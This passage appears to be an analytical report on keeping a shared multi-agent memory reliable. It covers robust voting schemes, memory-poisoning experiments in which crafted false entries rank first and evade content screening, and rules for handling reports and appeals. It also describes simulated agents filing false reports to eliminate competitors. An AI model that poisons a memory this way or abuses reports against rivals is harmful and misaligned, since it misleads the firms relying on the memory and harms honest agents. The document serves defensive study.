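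The faulty agents in these tests were weaker models that tried to answer correctly and reported their confidence as asked, not models that tried to deceive the group. Each task had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because stronger models tended to get them right and weaker ones wrong. The results therefore show that confidence can help a group find its most capable member, which is much easier than resisting deception. The probe would also be hard to use in the purchasing memory, because the firms would have to give one another access to their models' internals.

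### Letting the receiver do the scoring

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested CP-WBFT with agents that gave wrong answers and claimed a confidence of 1. Four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol initially solved every problem in a set of competition mathematics, but their accuracy fell to 10% after they exchanged answers with three of these lying agents under CP-WBFT.

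Lee and colleagues' own system, called SAC, ignores what agents say about their own confidence:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It receives its neighbours' answers and scores those too.
3. Of the answers that score below its own, it discards up to *F* of the lowest.
4. It revises its answer in light of the rest, and the process repeats.

Here *F* is the number of bad neighbours each agent should be able to withstand. The network also needs enough connections for good answers to spread despite the discarding. Lee and colleagues require it to be *(F + 1)-robust*, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Seven fully connected agents meet this condition for *F* = 3, because the smaller of any two groups has at most three members, each with at least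 four neighbours outside the group.

With SAC, the four strong agents were 93% accurate on the competition problems, far better than 10% but worse than the 100% they had before communicating. In a test on 500 mathematics problems with small open models and one liar, the weaker honest agents gained more, improving from 42–44% to 55–60%, while the stronger ones improved from 68% to about 71%. Seven agents needed 91 model calls per question to complete six rounds.

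SAC's mathematical guarantee is that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high, in that agent's judgment, as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. It doesn't guarantee that the scores track the truth, so an overconfident agent can keep rejecting correct answers. Mathematics suits SAC because an agent can check a solution by working through it. C can't check a valve rating without opening the data sheet, and then it no longer needs the other agents' opinions. Lee and colleagues also tested SAC against only one kind of lying, in networks of seven or nine agents.

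### Combining the scores of several evaluators

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system with two groups of agents. *Workers* answer the question, and *evaluators* score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system combines the evaluators' scores by finding their *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With a single criterion, this would be the ordinary median. The system then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

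DecentLLMs got 71 of 100 difficult exam questions right. Jo estimates that a system in which agents vote on one leader's answer would get 64 right if it required a two-thirds majority and 50 if it required a simple one. Jo made these estimates by assuming that the vote would approve an answer of a certain middling rank, without running such systems, so the size of DecentLLMs' advantage is uncertain.

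Jo also tested dishonest evaluators on one question. Eight evaluators scored honestly, and the dishonest ones gave full marks to a corrupted answer and zero to the rest. With up to six dishonest evaluators, the correct answer won. With seven, the corrupted answer won, even though honest evaluators were still the majority.

An honest majority may not be enough when its members disagree widely. The honest evaluators' scores for one answer ranged from 17 to 94 out of 100. Their judgment was also unreliable, since one wrong answer received a combined score of 83 and one correct answer only 56. The geometric median can limit the influence of a few dishonest evaluators, but it can't correct errors that honest evaluators share.

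### Reducing weight on weak evidence

In MiniRep, the voting system that checks each agent's current answer as well as its record, Zhang and colleagues multiply the weight from the record by

exp(3*d* − 8*r*),

where *d* is how far the current answer's quality score lies above the group's median and *r* is its estimated risk, from 0 to 1. An answer of median quality with a risk of 0.1 keeps 45% of its weight. If the detector blocks an answer, *r* is at least 0.9 and the weight falls by a further factor of 100, so even an agent with an excellent record loses almost all its influence.

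For *m* agents that run on the same model, the combined weight can't exceed the largest individual weight multiplied by

1 + 0.15(√*m* − 1).

Three equally weighted copies together count for at most 1.11 times as much as one, and nine for 1.3 times. A's operator would therefore gain much less from adding copies, as long as the software had data showing that they shared a model. MiniRep assumes that a registry supplies this data and that agents keep their identities.

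MiniRep was more accurate than all seven rival methods in 84 of 112 mathematics tests with attackers, even though its detector was poor at identifying them. Across the five kinds of attack it was trained on, the detector flagged only about 35% of attackers' answers, while also flagging 9% of other agents' answers. These error rates would be unacceptable for confiscating agents' deposits. They do less harm when the software only reduces an agent's weight on one question, since other agents can still supply the right answer.

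MiniRep's advantage came partly from its higher score without attackers, which averaged 66.8% in mathematics, compared with 55.3% for the Beta system. Attacks lowered MiniRep's score by 4.8 percentage points and Beta's by only 0.9. When all the agents ran on weaker models, Beta did slightly better under attack, at 36.0% against 35.7%. The tests may also have favoured MiniRep because its detector could flag at most 30% of the agents, which was exactly the share of attackers, and the operator of a real memory wouldn't know that share.

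### When 1.2% of the memory is false

Agents in these voting systems all answer the same question, but an agent that uses a shared memory sees only the entries its search returns. An attacker can word a false entry so that it appears near the top of the results. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured the damage this does.

The experiment used LongMemEval, a test that hides the answer to each question among about 50 past chat sessions. For each of 120 questions, a language model invented a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it as fact. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the false exchange gave the number as 15. The exchanges reused the question's key words but contained no instructions or hidden tricks. The 360 false exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory.

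Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. The search returned 15 entries per question, three of which were false on average, and a false entry came first every time. The memory software, Aegis, screens all new entries for harmful content. This screening caught none of the 360 false entries, although in a separate test it caught 83% of malicious instructions hidden in outside material. A better content filter would probably not have helped, because it could not distinguish a wrong number of playlists from the right one without already having the answer.

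Aegis also ranks entries from untrusted channels lower. Leaving out some smaller terms, an entry's rank depends on

*w*ₛ × similarity to the question + *w*ₜ × trust,

where trust is 0 for untrusted channels and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An untrusted entry therefore comes out ahead if its similarity exceeds that of a trusted entry by more than 0.7*w*ₜ/*w*ₛ. With the default weights (*w*ₛ = 0.60 and *w*ₜ = 0.15), the required lead is 0.175. The false entries had a lead of about 0.32, so the default setting made no measurable difference. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the required lead to 0.544.

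In the first experiment, only the false entries were labeled untrusted. This made the label an unrealistically good sign of falsehood, so Karunanidhi added two tests. In one, harmless material made up about 94% of the untrusted entries. In the other, the memory contained no false entries, but the evidence for the correct answers came through untrusted channels.

| Contents of the memory | No down-ranking | Default weights | Stronger weights |
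|---|---|---|---|
| False entries untrusted, everything else trusted | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.475 |
| False entries among mostly harmless untrusted ones | 0.317 | Not tested | 0.700 |
| Correct evidence untrusted, no false entries | 0.858 | Not tested | 0.042 |

The 0.700 is a best case because none of the harmless untrusted entries contained an answer, so ranking them lower also removed distractions. In the last test, the search didn't return the correct evidence for any question. The agent declined to answer in 96% of cases, which is safer than giving a wrong answer but leaves the memory almost useless. Karunanidhi estimates that if only a tenth of the evidence came through untrusted channels, the agent would be unable to answer about a tenth of the questions it otherwise could.

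With the stronger weights, an untrusted entry with a perfect similarity of 1 ranks below any trusted entry with a similarity above 0.46. A memory full of related material will nearly always contain enough trusted entries above that level to fill the results. Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work well here. The lead an attacker can gain through wording is about as large as the normal differences in similarity between entries, so a weight strong enough to stop the attacker also shuts out honest untrusted entries.

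These results come from one memory system, which Karunanidhi's own company develops, with one search model and one model answering the questions. The attack was simple, and an attacker who refined the wording could do more damage. The last test was deliberately extreme, but the purchasing memory could come close to it, because C's firm might label every other firm's entries as untrusted, and even the maker's data sheet would probably arrive through a web page.

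### A limit on untrusted entries

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the trust weight with a cap on the share of search results that untrusted entries may fill. An attacker couldn't get more places than the cap allows, however cleverly the entries were worded. The search would also reserve some places for untrusted entries, so that trusted ones couldn't crowd them out completely. Nobody has yet built or tested this for Aegis.

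The cap's effect would depend heavily on its size. In the main experiment, false entries took three of the 15 places, so a cap of three would have changed nothing. A cap of one would have left a single false entry beside the trusted evidence. As in Li and colleagues' tests, the true entries would probably reduce the harm without eliminating it.

A low cap can also exclude correct evidence if that evidence is untrusted. If A's 400 °C and the laboratory's 300 °C compete for one place, the entry worded more like C's question takes it. The firms could reserve at least two places and fill them from different operators, giving preference to entries that disagree. This would require correct labels for channels and operators, such as labels the software sets when an agent writes an entry. C would then receive both temperatures, and the conflict would show that it had to open the data sheet before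 ordering.

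## Reports, strikes and appeals

When C opens the data sheet and finds 300 °C, it can report A's entry as false. The firms then have to decide what consequences the report should have for A and B, and how to repair the harm if the report is wrong. Online platforms, which have long experience with such decisions, usually escalate penalties from a warning to a ban and let the accused appeal.

### Strikes that expire

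YouTube usually gives the owner of a channel several chances before removing it:

| Violation | Usual consequence |
|---|---|
| First | A warning |
| Next | A first strike and one week without posting |
| Another within 90 days of the first strike | A second strike and two weeks without posting |
| A third strike within the same 90 days | Possible permanent removal |

Each strike expires 90 days after YouTube issues it. A warning expires only if the channel's owner takes a short course on the rule and then doesn't break it again for 90 days. YouTube emails the owner to explain what it removed, which rule the content broke, how this affects the channel and what to do next. The owner can appeal. YouTube can end a channel without warning for severe abuse. Owners may not use a second channel to get around a restriction.

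In an older post, from before it added the course, YouTube (2019) reported that 94% of users with a first strike never got a second. This doesn't prove that strikes work, because some of these users would have stopped breaking the rules anyway, and others may have given up posting or opened another channel. YouTube acknowledged in *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* that even a strike for an unintentional violation can cost a creator income.

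Counting strikes would be unfair to agents because they write so much. An agent that writes ten entries a day produces 900 in 90 days. If it is careful and gets 1% of them wrong, and other firms discover half of these errors, that makes four or five, enough for a warning and three strikes. A person who posts one video a week would have to break the rules in almost a third of their videos to get the same result.

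The firms should therefore look at an agent's error rate and treat errors with a single cause as one offence. If A misreads a column and copies 40 wrong ratings from it within a minute, A's operator has no chance to respond to the first error before A makes the other 39.

### Rating a source by subject and period

Wikipedia's volunteer editors rate whole publications instead of counting offences. Since 2018 they have kept a public list with five main ratings, from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". Editors should normally avoid a "generally unreliable" source. They may use a "deprecated" one only in narrow cases, such as to support uncontroversial statements about the source itself. The British newspaper *Daily Mail* became the first deprecated source after a discussion in 2017.

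A rating can cover a single subject or period. Editors rate Fox News's coverage of politics and science separately from its other reporting. They consider the technology site CNET reliable until its sale in October 2020 and generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing AI-generated articles with many errors. They reached no consensus on the two years in between. The firms could likewise rate A's entries separately before and after its operator changes its model, so that the new model's errors don't discredit the old one's entries.

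These decisions take a lot of work. In one case, 120 editors spent two months discussing the reliability of a single advocacy group. An operator could replace its agent several times in that period, so this kind of public discussion would work better for a reseller's website or a parts catalogue that many agents cite than for a single agent, since one decision would help all the agents that cite it.

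### Complaints and unreliable reporters in EU law

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets rules for how online platforms handle illegal content and enforce their own terms. Its rules on complaints and reports are a useful model, even though a false statement isn't necessarily illegal and the act may not cover a private memory shared by a few firms.

Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lets users challenge a platform's decision. If a complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. The platform must also explain its answer to the complaint and tell the user about other remedies, including out-of-court settlement. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so a platform can't leave them entirely to software.

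Under *Article 22*, national regulators can appoint expert organisations as "trusted flaggers", and a public database lists them. Platforms must handle their reports first. If a flagger sends many vague or poorly supported reports, the platform tells the regulator, which can withdraw the status. According to IRIS Merlin (2026), the European Commission published draft guidelines on trusted flaggers in 2026, including on how to revoke their status. In the purchasing memory, an independent testing laboratory could be a trusted flagger.

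Article 23, on misuse, requires a platform to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period. The platform must also stop processing reports and complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, after warning them. According to Prighter's copy of the text, it must assess each case individually.

These penalties match the offence, since someone who files baseless reports can no longer report but can still post. If C filed bad reports, the firms could likewise ignore its next report and still accept its measurements.

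### Agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, lets volunteers write short corrections to posts and rate one another's corrections. A simple majority could promote notes that favour its own side, so X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful (Purnell, 2026, *AI Writers on Community Notes*).

The software learns from past ratings who usually disagrees. In its basic form, it predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

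*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generously the user rates notes, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the user and the note. *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and X shows the note if *i*ₙ is high enough.

Suppose 90 of 100 raters have a viewpoint of 1 and the other ten have −1. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and *μ* + *i*ᵤ is 0.5 for everyone. If only the 90 find a note helpful, the formula fits the ratings with *f*ₙ = 0.5 and *i*ₙ = 0, so the note gets no credit for its 90% support. If all 100 find it helpful, the fit gives *f*ₙ = 0 and *i*ₙ = 0.5.

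The real software also pulls *i*ₙ towards zero when a note has few ratings. This prevents a handful of people from deciding the result, but a good note can fail because few people saw it. Purnell found that most notes never receive a verdict.

A published note leaves the post in place but seems to reduce its spread. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) cite one study that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared. Another estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% and roughly doubled the odds that authors would delete them. According to *Facebook Community Notes*, Meta has adopted a similar system that notifies the author and doesn't restrict who can see the post.

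For the claim about refurbished valves, the firms could require agreement between agents that sell valves and agents that buy them, so that neither group could outvote the other. This wouldn't help if both groups made the same mistake, and the firms don't need it for a temperature rating they can look up.

### How AI note writers gain and lose their quota

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI programs to write notes, which human volunteers then rate. A new AI writer first has to pass three automatic checks on its 50 most recent practice notes:

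- At least 95% must have working links.
- At least 98% must be free of harassment and abuse, according to a classifier.
- At least 30% must score above the bottom fifth of notes that people found helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth. The score comes from a model that predicts whether a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.

After that, the writer's daily quota depends on its *hit rate*, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by the total:

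| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

The quota rises gradually between these points. A writer with 18 helpful notes and 4 unhelpful ones out of 100 has a hit rate of 14% and may write 170 notes a day. If at least three of a writer's last five notes with a verdict were unhelpful, the quota falls to five a day. If at least eight of the last ten were unhelpful, it falls to two.

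The quota never reaches zero, so even a failing writer keeps receiving ratings and can show that it has improved, unlike the agents shut out in Cairn's simulation. The software can also leave notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings out of the hit rate for the past 14 days, so writers don't have to lose their quota just because nobody read their notes.

The results look good, but the effect of the quotas is hard to separate from other factors. Purnell found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes publicly between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human ones. Among notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded. Miller, Baxter and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the first year. They work for SpaceXAI, which runs both Community Notes and the largest AI writer on it.

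Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same X posts. Raters with different political views liked the AI notes more on average, but X showed 13% of them, compared with 18% of the human notes. The AI notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness than the human notes.

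None of these comparisons tested AI writers without quotas. The entry checks excluded few writers directly. Of the 65 accounts that began, five failed on quality, 13 never submitted 50 notes, and 15 passed but published nothing. X, then called Twitter, also began requiring human writers to do well at rating other people's notes before writing their own, and said this greatly improved average quality, according to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*.

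### Agents that report their competitors

X's volunteers don't usually compete with the people whose notes they rate. Firms in a purchasing memory may compete directly, and an agent could report a correct entry to damage a rival. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this problem in three simulated environments:

- **Marketing.** Between 16 and 64 agents advertise products, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourite posts. The rules forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
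- **Chatbots.** Between 16 and 64 agents compete in pairs to answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The rules forbid harmful content and misinformation.
- **Fishing.** Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake with up to 3,000 fish. The stock grows back unless it falls below 100, which ends the fishing for everyone. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest reports of catches.

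Each simulation ran for up to 15 rounds, and half the agents were bad. Some bad agents ran on a model that Ye and Steinhardt had trained on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to these environments. Others received one of three prompts, listed here from mildest to strongest: an instruction to win at all costs, a hint that they could use the rules to remove rivals, or an instruction to remove rivals by filing reports.

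Any agent could report another and give a reason. Removal was permanent. Agents could see who had been removed, but not who had reported whom.

Under the simplest rule, any agent that was reported was removed. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the agents trained on bad data filed many false reports, and good agents were removed almost as quickly as bad ones. One marketing agent reasoned that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Nobody had trained or told these agents to abuse reports.

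In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that these agents were also acting out of self-interest, because removing an agent that overfishes leaves more fish for the rest. Bad agents with the mildest prompt were less selective and filed so many false reports that most fishing agents were gone within three rounds.

### Five ways to handle a report

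Ye and Steinhardt compared that simple rule with four others:

1. **Naive** removes every reported agent.
2. **Checked** has a small language model read the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's reason. It removes the accused only if the model finds a clear violation.
3. **Backfire** adds a penalty to Checked by removing the reporter if the model rejects the report.
4. **RepVote** gives every agent a reputation as a reporter. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a total against the accused, and the model checks the case only when the total reaches 2/3.
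5. **EscRepVote** works like RepVote, but each further false report costs the reporter more than the one before.

Let *v* be the number of valid reports an agent has filed and *f* the number of false ones. RepVote calculates its reputation as

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*),

and EscRepVote as

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

The factor *k* sets how heavily false reports count, and Ye and Steinhardt used *k* = 3. Newcomers start at 2/3 under both formulas, so one report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check.

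Suppose C has filed four valid reports and two false ones. RepVote gives it (2 + 4)/(3 + 4 + 2) = 0.67, the same as a newcomer, so its next report will still lead to a check. EscRepVote gives it (2 + 4)/(3 + 4 + 3 × 3) = 0.375, and its next report will lead to a check only if other agents also report the accused. C would need 14 more valid reports to return to 0.67.

EscRepVote's steeper penalty makes it harder to hide false reports among true ones. An agent that files 300 reports can include 100 false ones under RepVote, but only nine under EscRepVote, without falling below its starting reputation.

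Ye and Steinhardt tested all five rules in 12 settings, combining the three environments with the four kinds of bad agent. To score a rule, they tracked the share of violators it removed against the share of innocent agents it removed. They then compared the result with removal at random, which scores 1:

| Rule | Lowest score | Highest score | Settings where it came first | Settings where it came first or second |
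|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 | 3 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 | 6 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 | 4 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 | 11 |

No rule did best in every setting. Backfire did best against agents instructed to abuse reports, because those agents soon got themselves removed. It did worse than random among chatbots trained on bad data, because it also removed good agents for honest mistakes. EscRepVote seldom had the highest score but never did badly, so it is the safer choice when the firms don't know what kind of attacker to expect. It also needed less checking than Checked in eight of the 12 settings.

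Small differences between the rules may be due to chance, since Ye and Steinhardt averaged the main results over only eight runs per setting. In a separate four-run test, EscRepVote scored 3.40 in a marketing setting where it had scored 2.76 before. A language model labeled the violators, and its labels matched those of a more expensive model for 81% to 89% of agents.

The simulations left out several problems that a shared memory would have. Removed agents couldn't return under new names, and nobody attacked the model that checked the reports. Every agent was either good or bad, and none were merely careless. Permanent removal was the only penalty, so the results don't show how well warnings, temporary suspensions or limits on posting would work.

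EscRepVote could also silence honest agents over time. If 5% of an agent's reports are honest mistakes, its reputation is 0.68 after 100 reports and 0.20 after 1,000. Ye and Steinhardt proved that any steady share of false reports eventually drives the reputation to zero. The firms could avoid this by counting only the last 100 reports, much as YouTube's strikes expire.

A low reputation is a poor reason to ignore a warning about a dangerous valve. If C attaches the maker's data sheet to its report, the firms should check the report whatever C's reputation, because anyone can confirm the evidence in seconds.

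### A fair procedure for A and B

Other agents could copy A's entry within seconds of C's report, so the software should mark it as disputed immediately. A mark does little harm if the report is wrong, since the entry remains visible. Penalties can wait until the operators have had a chance to answer.

**Notice.** The firms should notify the operators of A and B, because the agents may not remember a notice in their next session. The notice could contain the same information as YouTube's emails. The software should group errors that seem to have the same cause, because A's operator might overlook an important notice if A's 40 wrong ratings led to 40 separate ones.

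The operators also need to know whether the reporter competes with them. Ye and Steinhardt suggest treating a report against a direct rival differently from other reports. If naming the reporter would expose it to retaliation, the firms could disclose the conflict of interest but identify the reporter only to the person judging the case.

The evidence against A should include the data sheet as it stood when A wrote the entry, in case the maker later lowered the rating. The case against B needs a log showing that B retrieved A's entry but didn't open the data sheet. Automatic attribution identifies the wrong agent too often to replace these records.

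An agent's operators could have three working days to reply to a report about it, as in the insurance scheme for agents. An agent can write a convincing explanation of its conduct in seconds, but that may not match what it did, so the logs should count for more than the explanation.

Agents can also file appeals with almost no effort. Suppose 100 agents each write ten entries a day, 4% are wrong, and the firms discover half of the errors. That makes 20 cases a day. If each case takes 27 minutes, the average for experts labeling failures, the firms need nine hours of skilled work every day.

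Software could therefore handle warnings and small changes to scores, leaving people to decide suspensions and the loss of deposits. If an operator repeatedly files baseless appeals, the firms could warn it and then, as under Article 23, stop processing its appeals against minor penalties for a while. They should still hear its appeals against serious penalties.

**Proportion.** If this is A's first offence, the firms could correct the entry, issue a warning and check A's other entries from the same table. A suspension would make sense if random checks then found a high error rate, or if there were evidence that A's operator had lied to sell the valve. B made one observation look like two, so it should also get a warning, and the firms should add the missing link to A's entry. If B had named A, readers could have discounted the paraphrase, and there would be little reason to penalize B.

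**Correction of a wrongly lowered score.** If B's operator proves that B did name A and that the memory's software lost the link, the firms should recalculate B's score from the full record without the mistaken verdict. Adding back the lost points can give the wrong result if penalties escalate, because the size of each penalty depends on how many came before it. For example, if two of C's reports were judged false and the firms find that one was valid, C's EscRepVote reputation rises from 0.375 to 7/11, or about 0.64.

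By the time B's score is corrected, other agents may have rejected its entries or noted in their private memories that B is unreliable. The firms should publish the reversal as an entry linked to the original penalty and notify everyone who looked up the old score. They can't correct every private note, which is another reason to hold back a penalty until B has answered.

A fixed period like YouTube's 90 days suits agents poorly, since one agent may write thousands of entries in that time and another none. If the firms suspend A, they could let it write ten entries a day to a separate area, check each one, and restore its access if no more than one of 100 entries is wrong. A source with a 1% error rate would pass about 74% of the time, and one with a 4% error rate only about 9%.

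At 5 cents per check, the test would cost $5 and take ten days. The firms should limit how often A can repeat it, because even a careless source would eventually pass by luck. They should also keep checking a random sample of A's entries afterwards, in case its operator made it careful only for the test.
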